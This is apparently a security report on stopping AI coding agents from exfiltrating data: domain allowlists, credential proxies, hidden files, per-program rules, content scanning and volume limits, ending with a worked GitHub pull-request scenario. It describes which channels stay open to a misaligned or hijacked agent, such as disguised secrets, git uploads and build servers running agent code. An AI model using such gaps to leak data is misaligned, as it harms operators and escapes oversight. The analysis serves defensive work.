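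Anthropic runs this proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs. The company says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if an agent took full control of the virtual machine. The proxy presumably would not, because it runs inside that machine. Anthropic explains why the fix should work but gives no test results.

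### Keeping other secrets out of the sandbox

The agent may also find passwords and keys in files on the machine. An operator can list such files and forbid access to them, or hide everything except what the agent's tools need.

Zhao's results support hiding files by default rather than blocking listed locations. A command sandbox that blocked three well-known credential folders failed to stop four of ten attempts to read secrets, because those secrets were stored elsewhere. Aegis OS blocked all ten. On Linux, it hides users' home directories and restores access only to selected tools, so it also protects files there that nobody thought to list. The macOS version blocks listed patterns, and the published list includes the folder that the test used as an unfamiliar location, so the macOS result is weaker evidence that the system would protect secrets in unexpected places.

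This control protects credentials and unrelated private files from all three kinds of agent, even if every network filter fails. It cannot protect the code the agent is working on. It also interferes with tasks that need real secrets, such as testing a program against a live database. One of the three operations that ZTAC failed was reading a project's configuration through a Python program.

### Rules per program

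OpenShell also checks which program is opening a connection. It permits the connection only if the program and the destination appear in the same rule, and it refuses a program whose file has changed since its first use. In an example from NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI agent to only git* (2026), one rule lets git and the GitHub command-line tool reach GitHub, and a separate rule covers the package registry.

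Rules that allow only listed programs to use the network can stop a malicious package from making its own connection to GitHub, or a careless agent's script from uploading a file there. They do much less against a misaligned agent, because it can run git itself and choose what to send. The size of the data makes no difference. Normal work can continue if the operator lists every program that needs the network, but a project with unusual tools may need many rules, and broad patterns can let through the programs the rules are meant to block.

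NVIDIA's *Which open-source agent sandbox enforces per-binary network allowlists to prevent data exfiltration?* (2026) claims that per-binary allowlists prevent exfiltration because a program allowed to reach GitHub cannot use that permission to send files to an arbitrary host. An ordinary domain allowlist also prevents that. NVIDIA's security guide is more cautious and describes every allowed destination as a potential exfiltration path. None of these pages reports a measurement.

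### Content inspection

ZTAC and Aegis OS both scan outgoing requests for text that looks like a private key or a common type of access token. When Commey removed ZTAC's scanner, two more attacks succeeded, so the scanner stops some recognizable secrets. It can miss a secret in another form, as shown by the two attacks that succeeded against the full system.

Scanning, like commercial data loss prevention tools, is therefore most useful against careless agents. It may also catch hijacked agents whose attackers did not try to hide the data. It offers little protection for source code, because a pull request is supposed to contain source code. Zhao acknowledges that an agent with legitimate write access could still send out proprietary code or disguised secrets. A scanner may also block harmless work, such as a test file that contains a fake key.

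Commey suggests the more thorough approach of tracking how data flows from sensitive files to outgoing requests. This can take a lot of compute. In results cited in *Permission Denied*, CaMeL, a system that enforces a security policy on an agent's actions, used 2.8 times as many tokens, and its task completion rate was several percentage points lower.

Tracking would also be awkward for a coding agent because almost everything it writes depends on private code. The policy would have to let that code go only to the company's own repository, so the operator would still need to control which repository and account the agent uses.

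### Volume limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, copying them should produce unusually heavy traffic, which security systems can block. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to copy a model before someone noticed.

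Anthropic aimed its new security measures mainly at sophisticated attackers outside governments, but a limit on outbound traffic would apply equally to a misaligned agent. The company called the controls preliminary and published no measurements, and it wrote in its full report that the initial implementation would almost certainly be imperfect. Setting limits had the side benefit of forcing the company to learn how data was leaving its systems.

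OpenAI's redesign also detects unusual data volumes, again without published results. Neither company's limits would do much to protect small secrets. Under a cap of 10 megabytes a day, a terabyte of weights would take about 270 years to transfer, but 20 megabytes of source code would take two days and 250,000 access tokens would take one. The cap would also stop an agent from pushing large images or datasets, so an operator might need a higher one for some projects.

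### Flaws in the controls themselves

Most of these controls run in a proxy or broker, which an agent can attack. Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC while building and reviewing it, even though its trusted code is only about 3,200 lines long, excluding outside libraries. Seven of the flaws were versions of the problem that ZTAC was meant to solve. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from Cowork, where the widely used isolation software held up but the proxy Anthropic had written itself failed.

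OpenAI is responding by restricting network access at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, so that one flaw should not be enough to escape. It also plans to have its own models attack these defenses regularly. However, the second layer will not stop an upload that both layers allow.

### An agent that installs packages and opens pull requests

Suppose an agent has to install packages and open pull requests in one private GitHub repository. Its allowlist contains GitHub and a public package registry. Its sandbox holds a GitHub token that can write to several repositories and create new ones, along with some unrelated passwords. The table adds the controls one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place, and assumes each works as designed.

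| Control added | What it removes | What the agent can still send out |
|---|---|---|
| Domain allowlist | Connections to other domains | Anything it can read, through GitHub or the registry |
| Read-only package mirror | Publishing to the registry | Anything it can read, through GitHub |
| GitHub token held by a proxy that rejects other credentials | Leaks of the token and use of other accounts | Uploads anywhere the company's account can write, including new public repositories |
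| Request and path limits | Gists, new repositories and other existing repositories | Code and text in one repository |
| Other secrets kept out | Leaks of unrelated passwords and files | The project's code and what the agent has learned from it |
| Rules per program | Connections by programs that do not need them | The same material, through git and the pull-request tool |
| Content inspection | Recognizable secrets that remain in the project | Source code, ordinary text and disguised secrets |
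| Volume limit | Large transfers | Smaller amounts of the same material |

The path limits make the biggest difference here because they exclude every public place on GitHub. The agent's writes then stay in a private repository, so a misaligned agent would need a reader who already has access, which could be another agent.

The result would be different with a public repository, because anyone could read the agent's pull requests and the remaining channel would lead directly to outsiders. But the repository's code would already be public, so an operator who kept all other private data out of the sandbox would have little to lose. The danger arises when a sandbox holds private data and can write to a public repository. Commey recommends giving no single agent both sensitive data and a way to send it out.

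The table leaves out the agent's connection to its language model. Even if a proxy restricts that connection to the company's own account, the model's vendor still receives private code.

Pull requests also create a risk outside the sandbox, because build servers and developers may later run the code. In Commey's tests, all eight attacks that left files for other tools to run succeeded against both the allowlist and the command sandbox. ZTAC and Aegis OS require approval for many kinds of files that run automatically, but Commey notes that ordinary tests and build files run too, and that these can be judged only by reviewing the change. If a build server has open internet access and runs the agent's code before anyone reviews it, the code could send data out without passing through the sandbox's controls. The operator therefore also needs to restrict the build server's outbound traffic.
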